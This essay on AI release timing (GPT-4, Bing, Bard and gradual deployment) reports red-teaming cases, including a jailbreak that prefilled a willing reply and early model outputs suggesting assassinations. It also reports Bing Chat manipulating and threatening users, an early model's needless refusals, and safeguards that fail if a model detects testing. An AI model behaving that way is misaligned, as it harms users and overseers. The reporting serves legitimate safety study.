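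The idea is plausible because outsiders find it hard to tell a company that is holding a model back from one that is about to launch. Either way, they hear only that the model exists. By withholding Claude, Anthropic had made the choice equivalent to staying silent in the prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI could not know this. Anthropic could have announced that it was withholding Claude. That might have reassured OpenAI, but it would also have revealed to every other AI company that a chatbot good enough to withhold was now possible.

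## The months between training and releasing GPT-4, 2022–2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In between, it refined the model, invited outsiders to attack it, and asked forecasters whether the launch would speed up its rivals. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on an older, much weaker model in November 2022, it had already been testing GPT-4 for about three months. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, released a version of GPT-4 to the public before OpenAI did.

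### Six, seven or eight months

OpenAI dates its launch preparations from early August, a little over seven months before the release. People also describe the gap as six or eight months because OpenAI has used both figures. Its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, mentions six months of "iteratively aligning" the model, meaning training it to do what users want within limits the company sets. An early version of OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, gave eight months for safety research, risk assessment and iteration, but the current version gives six. The larger figure may have come from counting every calendar month from August through March.

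"Finished training" almost certainly meant that pretraining was over, because fine-tuning went on for months. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company spent about six months after pretraining making GPT-4 safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’*).

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on human rankings of its answers, as it did with ChatGPT. It also used a copy of GPT-4 to grade replies against written rules, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and penalising refusals of harmless ones. To reduce invented facts, staff used answers that ChatGPT's users had flagged as false. This part of GPT-4's safety work depended on OpenAI having already released the weaker chatbot.

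OpenAI began recruiting outside red teamers in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, with expertise in subjects such as chemistry, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). OpenAI used the experts' findings to collect more data to train GPT-4 to refuse requests for dangerous chemicals. Its own staff were still red-teaming the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

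### What changed in the model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and the system card contain these results:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result for the released GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests that its rules forbid | GPT-3.5 | 82% less often |
| Handling sensitive requests, such as medical questions, as its policy requires | GPT-3.5 | 29% more often |
| Toxic text on a standard set of prompts | GPT-3.5 | 0.73% of outputs, down from 6.48% |
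| Avoiding invented facts in open questions | GPT-3.5 | 19 percentage points higher |
| Avoiding additions when told to use only a supplied text | GPT-3.5 | 29 percentage points higher |
| Accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions | An earlier version | About 60%, up from 30% |

Most of these figures are weak evidence for the value of the delay, because they compare GPT-4 with a different, weaker model. Some of the improvement may have come from better pretraining, which was over by August.

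OpenAI's GPT-4 system card compares responses from an early version of the model with those from a later one. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version began listing ways. It also gave a general outline for building a bomb, a request the later version refused. Fine-tuning also removed some pointless refusals. The early version would not say where to buy cheap cigarettes, while the later one warned against smoking and then suggested some shops. OpenAI picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how often the model's behavior changed. The company acknowledged that people could still get around the safeguards.

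Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked Kahn, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He said the safeguards, terms of use, monitoring for abuse and better test results had together made OpenAI feel it was appropriate to go ahead with the release.

### Whether safety caused the delay

Sceptics suspected that OpenAI would have needed most of the seven months anyway. A base model may need careful prompting before it answers a question, so OpenAI had to fine-tune GPT-4 before many people would pay for it. The same training taught it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals also had commercial value, because few businesses would have bought a chatbot that helped with murder. Lowe described the work as making GPT-4 "both safer and easier to use", which fits this view.

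The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave to testers and a few customers in August 2022 was already useful. One of them, Nathan Labenz, was soon using it instead of Google search. Fine-tuning did not raise GPT-4's average exam scores, so the model had had most of the abilities that most impressed people in March 2023 since the previous summer. OpenAI could probably have sold a rougher GPT-4 that autumn with much weaker safeguards.

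Some of the delay was therefore restraint, but the full seven months should not be counted as a sacrifice for safety. OpenAI has not said publicly when it would otherwise have launched GPT-4. It also benefited from the model before the release, as its staff were using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 partly in stages. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got it with a usage cap and developers joined a waitlist, mainly because OpenAI expected to run short of computing capacity. At first, only one partner, an app called Be My Eyes, had access to the model's ability to interpret images.

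### The advice to wait another six months

OpenAI also considered how GPT-4 would affect other companies. In the system card, it gave acceleration risk as one reason it had spent six months on safety work.

OpenAI then recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, to estimate the risk from the launch. It asked them how changes to GPT-4's release date, publicity and sales method would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The technical report credits four people with this work, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who later left and became one of the company's best-known critics.

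The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. The delay would have moved the release to September 2023, counting from the actual launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra delay. It disclosed the forecasters' advice in the system card but did not explain there why it had not waited. It also wrote that recent launches had shown that a quiet approach to publicity could have limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned", presumably with ChatGPT's low-key launch in mind. The GPT-4 launch was not especially quiet, as OpenAI advertised a score in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam.

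OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, hardware and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. The secrecy may have made the model harder to copy, but Sutskever told Kahn that the main reason for it was competition.

The forecast is hard to weigh because OpenAI said that a delay would reduce acceleration but not by how much, which could mean slowing rivals by a week or by a year. OpenAI also called its method experimental. Waiting would have postponed income from the model and prolonged the gap between what OpenAI's testers had seen and what the public knew was possible. Google had already changed its plans because of ChatGPT, so a delay could no longer have prevented a race, though it might have slowed one.

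These are reasonable grounds for overruling the forecasters, but OpenAI did not give them, or any others, in the system card. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its leaders seriously considered waiting.

### Nathan Labenz and the red team

Nathan Labenz got early access to GPT-4 because his company, Waymark, was a small OpenAI customer. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls that OpenAI staff seemed unsure what they had built and asked him whether it might be useful in knowledge work. He replied that he preferred it to going to a doctor. He then asked to join a safety review and spent about two months on the red team, working 80 hours a week without pay.

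He thought the project was poor. It had about 30 participants, only half of them engaged, and most had little skill at writing prompts. OpenAI gave them little guidance. His count is compatible with OpenAI's figure of more than 50, because testing continued after he left in the autumn. Other testers did far less than he did. Lauren Kahn, who studies the risk of accidental conflict between countries, spent about 10 hours on direct testing, mostly with a version that lacked safety training, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023).

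The first version Labenz tested tried to satisfy any request. When he played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow progress, it eventually suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI later gave him a "safety" version, which the company expected to refuse all unsafe requests. It refused a blunt question about killing people, but answered when Labenz wrote the first few words of a willing reply for it. In a longer account, published as a transcript by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he says OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem, so he offered them screenshots.

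Labenz supported releasing GPT-4, which he judged too weak to help cause a catastrophe. He worried about its successor, because the model's abilities seemed to be improving much faster than OpenAI's control over them. When he asked what conditions GPT-4 had to meet before launch, staff said they couldn't tell him.

On the advice of friends in AI safety, Labenz took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had not used it. Another red teamer, apparently fearing that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race, reported the conversation to OpenAI. The company removed Labenz from the project. The director then told him she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

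Labenz told this story in November 2023, days after the board had fired Altman, and warned that his memory of the meeting may have changed with retelling. By then he had been reassured about OpenAI by its launch of ChatGPT with a weaker model and noticeably better safeguards, and had concluded that he had seen only an early and narrow part of its safety work.

Other testers found the process inadequate. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. It found the model ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune the versions it tested and never had access to the final one, which was better at solving problems. The center called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher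 on the red team, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such tests needed to go further.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft could also release GPT-4, because it had a licence to use OpenAI's models. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either one released them. Microsoft says that the board's processes date to 2021 and that the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. A model that crossed agreed capability thresholds was supposed to be reviewed before its first release and before its use in other products.

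In November 2022, while OpenAI was still working on GPT-4's safeguards, Microsoft tested a chatbot called Sidney with users of its Bing search engine in India. In a 2024 New York Times interview republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo cited the test as an example of how rarely safety procedures slowed anything down. He said some of his colleagues thought the model had gone into Bing before anyone had tested it adequately. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this at the time.

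Two later investigations support Kokotajlo. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's own directors. That winter he had also told them the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker also reported that the test had bypassed the board, based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. They added that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

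If these accounts are right, Microsoft decided to go ahead, and Altman was at fault mainly for keeping that from his directors. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could be true, since a review might have followed the test. But a review can prevent harm only if it happens before the public gets the model. OpenAI's months of fine-tuning did not protect people who were already using Microsoft's version.

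### What Bing's users found

Microsoft announced the Bing chatbot in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and opened it to a small but growing group. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time. According to the same report, carried by Lokmat Times, only a few teams inside Microsoft could see the model's code and weights.

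Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, sulked or insisted on falsehoods. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his comments to Axios. "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab," he said. "You have to get it out and test it with people." This is one of the main arguments for early release, and Bing is a good test of it because people had already used and examined related versions of the model.

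| What users found in February 2023 | Whether anyone had reported it earlier |
|---|---|
| The chatbot turned strange or hostile in long conversations | Yes. Users in India had complained about this in November 2022. |
| It confidently stated falsehoods | Yes. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about inaccurate replies, and earlier models had the same fault. |
| Users could talk it out of following its rules | Yes, in a related version. Labenz had done this to OpenAI's "safety" model with simple tricks. |
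| It declared love for a user and tried to break up his marriage | Not in this form, though it happened in a long conversation, where trouble was already known. |
| It looked up people who had written about it and treated them as enemies | No earlier report is known. |

The last two rows support Mehdi. A tester with a checklist of forbidden subjects might never spend two hours discussing the chatbot's feelings, and the hostility towards named people arose partly because Microsoft had connected the model to web search. But the most important fault, deterioration in long conversations, was on record about three months before the launch. *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* and Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* both drew attention to the earlier complaints after the chatbot became notorious.

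The Indian test involved real use, so it supports the claim that ordinary users find faults, but it also suggests that finding them doesn't require a wide launch. Microsoft either missed the warning from this small trial or launched despite it. The worldwide launch mostly added embarrassment, and Microsoft limited conversations within days.

OpenAI's version of GPT-4 caused no comparable scandal in March, which suggests that longer preparation can remove such behaviour before release. The comparison is imperfect because Bing had web search and different instructions, and accounts conflict over how much safety training Microsoft's version had received.

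Public use did not guarantee that OpenAI would fix a known problem either. In 2022, Labenz gave OpenAI a prompt that told GPT-4 to pose as a criminal and trick someone into revealing personal information. He retested it on each new version and reported the results. The prompt worked when GPT-4 launched in March 2023 and kept working until November, when a new version refused the original wording but still complied with a subtler one.

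## How far a release speeds up rivals, and what holding back buys

When OpenAI disclosed its forecasters' advice to delay GPT-4, and when Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic held back Claude, neither said how much time a delay would gain. That depends on how strongly other companies react to a launch and how soon one of them would have launched something similar anyway.

### The acceleration argument

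A launch gives away information even when the company keeps its weights and methods secret. It proves that somebody can build a model of that ability. It also shows rivals which line of research is worth funding. Connor Leahy made this last complaint about GPT-3.

A popular product also draws money and engineers into AI, so developers can train larger models sooner. Competitors who fear losing customers release their own models earlier. Safety researchers then have less time to study each model before a stronger one replaces it, and governments have less time to write rules.

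The argument can fail at any of these steps. Rivals may already know what is possible. Investors may be moving money out of other AI projects. A company can rush out a chatbot without improving the underlying model. And faster progress does less harm if the same money and attention speed up safety research just as much.

### Google's "code red"

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that its management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai redirected many groups' work, and the company reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to develop and release AI products before a conference in May. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but did not deny that someone else had, according to Fortune (2023). Tabahriti reports in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin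 in ChatGPT fightback* that the company also asked its founders for help.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Employees who tested Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar" and "cringe-worthy". One found that following its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another said its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone seriously hurt or killed.

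Google's standards had changed in December. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders decided the public might forgive faults in products the company called "experiments". Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, met the group that reviewed products against Google's AI principles and suggested that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored products on several measures of readiness. To launch, a product still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, which meant reducing bias.

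In February a Google employee posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people saw it, and many agreed. *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) describes staff questioning the company's leaders about Bard in early March. That month members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that concluded Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the list to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

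On either account, the reviewers who wanted to wait lost. But some Google employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others had long wanted Google to release new technology early and improve it with feedback. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's earlier chatbot, said he saw "some positive changes" coming out of the code red.

Google's release of Bard is the best evidence that a launch can change a rival's decisions. Google had refused for about two years to release LaMDA, but it released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT came out, despite similar safety objections. Bard's answers were still unreliable, so competition is the most likely reason for the change.

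OpenAI has since reacted to a rival's release too. When Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Sam Altman sent staff his own "Code Red" memo and promised a new reasoning model the following week, according to Goldman (2025). Training takes months, so OpenAI could not have built that model in response. At most, Gemini 3 changed when OpenAI released a model it already had.

### Money, and what was already under way

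In January 2023 Microsoft announced another investment in OpenAI, which news outlets reported as $10 billion. In February Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Stanford's AI Index counted $25.2 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2023, about eight times as much as in 2022.

These figures fit the acceleration argument, but they don't show how much of the change ChatGPT caused. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to invest more in OpenAI. Microsoft was already testing its Bing chatbot, and OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4. Stable Diffusion had excited investors about image generators. Even without ChatGPT, 2023 would have brought new chatbots and much more investment.

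Some of the money also came from other areas of AI. The AI Index found that total private investment in AI fell in 2023, even as investment in generative AI rose sharply. Money that moved from, say, self-driving car software to language models still sped up language models, but the launch did not bring that money into AI.

Product launches are also an imperfect measure of research progress. When Google moved researchers onto products, it released chatbots sooner, but those researchers had less time for work that might have produced a stronger model. The timing of Google's reaction makes it nearly certain that ChatGPT had some effect, but the size of that effect is a matter of judgment because nobody can observe 2023 without ChatGPT.

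### When restraint pays

Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, described this kind of race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), more than three years before ChatGPT. They treat it as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. In their terms, a company "cooperates" if it keeps investing an acceptable amount in safety, which includes being willing to delay a release, and "defects" if it does not. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete over everything else.

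Consider a company deciding whether to hold back a model while one rival faces the same choice. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival holding back as well. The value of the outcome to the company is *a* if both hold back, *b* if it holds back alone, *c* if it launches alone, and *d* if both launch. Holding back is then worthwhile if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five conditions make this more likely.

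| Condition | For a company deciding whether to hold back | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| High trust (larger *p*) | It expects the rival to wait too | Commitments that outsiders can check |
| Shared upside (larger *a*) | It gains a lot if everyone waits | Customers who pay more for safer models |
| Low exposure (larger *b*) | It loses little by waiting alone | Customers who stay, or a long technical lead |
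| Low advantage (smaller *c*) | It gains little by launching alone | Regulation, and liability for harm |
| Shared downside (smaller *d*) | It expects a race to go badly for everyone | Convincing evidence of danger |

Amodei's comparison with the prisoner's dilemma is the harshest case, because *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*. Suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 4 and *d* is 1. Holding back is then worth 3*p* and launching is worth 3*p* + 1, so the company should launch even if it is certain that its rival will wait. If regulators impose fines that cut *c* from 4 to 2, launching is worth *p* + 1, and holding back is better if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back too.

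Askell and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint than the one-off game would suggest, because companies decide about releases repeatedly and can reward restraint or punish its absence. But a company can only reward restraint it can see, and in 2022 OpenAI could not tell that Anthropic was holding Claude back. Cooperation is harder when competition is close, because a small burst of speed is enough to take the lead. It is also harder when companies believe one of them will soon win for good, because the others would have no chance to retaliate.

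Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find much the same for governments. They model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence. Exactly one will build it first, and each can speed up by neglecting safety. If both think the prize for coming first outweighs the added risk, both tend to speed up. If they think the risk is greater, they may still race, but an agreement between them becomes more stable. These results depend on what the countries are assumed to believe, and the model cannot test whether those beliefs are right.

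By 2026, many AI company staff had accepted that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down by itself. More than 1,200 employees signed a petition acknowledging this, Axios reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that if one lab paused, "It would change who the front-runner is". *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that whenever one frontier developer discovers a sufficiently dangerous ability, all of them stop certain work until they have analysed the ability and taken precautions.

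But all this assumes that coming first is worth a great deal, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. The record since 2022 gives this doubt some support. Google held back for years and looked badly beaten in early 2023, when Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its phones. Less than three years later, Google's model was causing alarm at OpenAI. Anthropic held back too, and Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the race. Waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, as Perrigo suggests, but the company stayed at the frontier. Executives who say they cannot wait a few months may be overestimating how much the delay would hurt them.

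### A worked example

Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much time one company can buy by postponing a launch. Suppose developers across the field need *W* months to reach some dangerous capability at their present pace, and that publicity from the launch would multiply their pace by *m*. If the company launches today, they get there in *W*/*m* months. If it waits *x* months, they do *x* months of work at the old pace and the rest at the new one, which takes *x* + (*W* − *x*)/*m* months in total. The wait therefore delays the capability by

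*x*(1 − 1/*m*) months.

A rival's launch date limits *x*, because once a rival launches a similar model, the publicity arrives anyway and further waiting gains nothing. If a rival will be ready in three months, *x* can be at most three. This table gives the resulting delay in days, counting 30 days to a month.

| Effect of publicity on the field's speed | Rival ready in 1 month | Rival ready in 3 months | Rival ready in 6 months | Rival ready in 12 months |
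|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster (*m* = 1.1) | 3 | 8 | 16 | 33 |
| 25% faster (*m* = 1.25) | 6 | 18 | 36 | 72 |
| Twice as fast (*m* = 2) | 15 | 45 | 90 | 180 |

When a rival is three months behind, holding back delays the capability by 18 days if the publicity from a release would make the field 25% faster, and by about six weeks if it would double the field's speed. The delay can't exceed the rival's three-month lag, however strong the effect of publicity.

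Three months is a realistic limit. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Three months is also roughly the time between when Anthropic decided to hold back Claude and when ChatGPT launched. On these numbers, holding Claude back delayed later systems by between a week and a month and a half. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", but added that it was not clear-cut.

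The calculation assumes that the boost from publicity is immediate, permanent and equally large whoever launches, and that nobody hears about the withheld model. If news leaks and a rival speeds up, as may have happened with Claude, the company gains less time. It gains more if its restraint persuades rivals to wait too, because *x* then depends on the least patient company in the group.

The effect of publicity also varies from launch to launch. OpenAI could perhaps have held GPT-4 back for the full six months that its forecasters considered without another company matching it, since Anthropic did not release a model that beat GPT-4 by some measures until March 2024. But ChatGPT had already drawn the world's attention, so GPT-4's release could add less. If the release made the field only 10% faster, holding GPT-4 back for six more months would have delayed later systems by about 16 days.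 Microsoft would also have had to remove its own version of GPT-4 from Bing during that time.

Delaying a release is different from delaying internal use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, examine a rule that would make companies wait before using each new model for AI research. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The delay exceeds the wait because the rule applies to every new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

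Those forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI will speed up research. But Amodei has argued that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Neither the 60-day wait nor any single postponed launch in the worked example provides nearly that much time.

### Why some insiders think the cost is small

Paul Christiano led work on making language models safe at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued for publishing what evaluators learn about models' abilities, even though the findings might attract investment. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development.

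He thought that developers and governments take too few precautions when they underestimate AI, and that better understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent. People who build models already know what the models can do, so published findings mostly inform everyone else. The keenest developers were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so winning over a few more enthusiasts would add little speed.

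Christiano also argued that speeding up AI progress now partly slows it later, because fewer easy improvements will remain. For agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in steps, he guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, though he found anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He valued a day at least twice as highly once AI is very powerful, because researchers will then have more realistic systems to study and governments will be paying attention, so the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now. He still thought that raising investment in AI was harmful, but much less so than people feared.

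His argument applies only partly to releases. A company can publish test results without letting anyone use the model, which would give the public much of the information and cause less excitement. But few people read test results, and ChatGPT alerted politicians to AI in a way no technical report had. Eight months after ChatGPT launched, Amodei testified to the US Senate about catastrophic risks.

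The estimate of half a day also concerned software that had received little investment. Christiano expected the opposite for computing power, where progress now would lead to more progress later. If a launch persuades investors to pay for new chip factories, much of the acceleration will last. His point that enthusiasts were already working as hard as they could is stronger for 2023, when he wrote, than for November 2022, when many investors had not yet noticed language models.

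Other safety researchers doubt that anyone will use the later time well. They see no workable plan for what developers should do when dangerous capabilities arrive, and would prefer to slow down sooner. The employees' petition of 2026 gives them some support, because a company that cannot slow down alone will struggle to use the later days that are supposedly worth double.

One of Christiano's own examples suggests that restricting access can slow research. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people independently discovered that it reasoned better when it wrote out its steps, a technique that later became central to how the strongest models work. Christiano concluded that such ideas do not depend on any one person. But he also thought the technique had failed to spread at first partly because few people could use GPT-3.

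Amodei defends staying at the frontier on different grounds. He describes a "race to the top" in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Critics told Perrigo that Anthropic's frontier models heighten the competitive pressure it complains about. Rivals have followed Anthropic's example at least once, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy. But Anthropic introduced that policy in September 2023, when it was the smallest of the frontier developers and its public model was weaker than GPT-4, so Anthropic did not need to be in the lead for others to copy it.

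## The written case for gradual release and the replies to it, 2023–2025

OpenAI set out its case for iterative deployment in two documents. Sam Altman wrote the first, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023, between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The second, *How we think about safety and alignment*, came out in March 2025 and started the dispute over what lesson to draw from GPT-2's release.

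In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that nobody can plan well for artificial general intelligence (AGI) without experience of the systems that come before it. He wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. According to footnotes in the Alignment Forum's copy, OpenAI itself had not expected the size of models to matter so much, and had been wrong to think it should publish everything. Altman therefore wanted to release weaker systems first, so that people could work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low" and OpenAI would be less likely to have only one chance to get things right.

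This plan assumes that capability grows in fairly small steps, that the faults of present models resemble those of later ones, that people will not prepare for AI until they have used it, and that withheld progress builds up into an overhang more dangerous than releasing each model when it is ready. Critics have challenged all four assumptions, and they add that each release pays for a larger model.

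### What changed between the two documents

| Subject | Altman, February 2023 | OpenAI, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deployment on safety | It brings experience, but its harms could come to outweigh its benefits | It "aids rather than opposes safety" when progress is continuous |
| Races between developers | An unsafe race is one of the harms that could change OpenAI's plans | No mention |
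| Slowing down | Leading developers may need to slow down together at critical moments | No mention |
| Outside checks | Independent audits before release, and perhaps a review before training | Outside red teaming and work with government institutes |
| Response if risks grow | OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans, in ways Altman did not specify | Limit access to trusted users or controlled settings, or release only tools that the AI has made |
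| Lessons from earlier models | OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models | "Useful but not definitive" for future systems |

The biggest change concerns competition. In 2023 Altman wrote that OpenAI might change course if its releases were speeding up an unsafe race. The 2025 document omits that warning, although competition had become much fiercer by then. It is more practical in other ways. It describes what OpenAI might do with a model too dangerous for general release, and admits that experience with one kind of model may not carry over to the next.

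### The size of each step

In the 2025 document, OpenAI describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, a developer can learn most of what it needs to know about the next one by watching the current one. Altman had already placed AGI on a "continuum of intelligence" in 2023. But he also thought AI might accelerate its own development, and expected the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

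Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its new systems might differ significantly from anything it had deployed. He was not convinced by the company's assurance about small differences.

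Zvi Mowshowitz thinks several large jumps have already happened. His candidates from OpenAI alone are GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1, and Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. He worries more about jumps that make existing precautions useless. For example, a safeguard that works only if the model can't detect when it is being tested would fail with a stronger model that can. The stronger model's greater capability would also make that failure more dangerous.

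A developer can make the steps smaller by releasing intermediate versions. OpenAI did something like this when it launched ChatGPT on an older model a few months before GPT-4. But if progress speeds up, keeping the steps small leaves less time to learn from each one. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every *d* months and a company releases a model every *k* months. Each model is then 2^(*k*/*d*) times as capable as the one before. If ability doubles every four months, models released two months apart differ by a factor of 1.4, and models released a year apart by a factor of eight. If ability starts doubling every month, the company has to release a model every two weeks to keep the factor at 1.4.

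Two weeks may be enough to notice that a chatbot has become rude, but not to learn how it affects schools or elections. Gradual release therefore works as intended only if development doesn't speed up too much. Altman seems to have recognised this in 2023, when he wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. OpenAI left the idea out of its 2025 document, but its later post *AI progress and recommendations* raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches AI that can improve itself.

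### Whether today's faults predict tomorrow's

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for learning from real use in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever. Patel could not think of another branch of engineering that had made its products safe mostly by thinking about them. He said aeroplanes crash less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, because people used both and fixed the failures they noticed.

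Trial and error works as long as people survive the failures and can correct them. Investigators can study a plane crash and change the design of other planes. Some AI researchers fear that a sufficiently powerful system could cause a failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it. A reader who replied to Altman's essay on the Alignment Forum had some sympathy with his answer to this problem. The reader wrote that if people may die because they can't learn from AI by trial and error in the usual way, it isn't crazy to look for a way to make that possible.

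Weak models can reveal only some of the problems of strong ones. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that its confidence in deploying models had so far rested on "our models' own limitations", because even without safeguards, its most advanced models had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Several years of releases without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's safeguards would work on a model that could cause one.

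Trager thought OpenAI was moving away from theory and called it strange to rely less on any available tool. OpenAI had written that it would learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", which still allows for some theory. But theory matters more when the next system may fail in ways that the current one cannot.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful abilities before a company had dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI tests its models before and after release, and the 2025 document includes both kinds of testing, so Chaudhry's objection applies mainly to faults that the pre-release tests miss.

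OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw while using a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. None of the company's existing tests had covered them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

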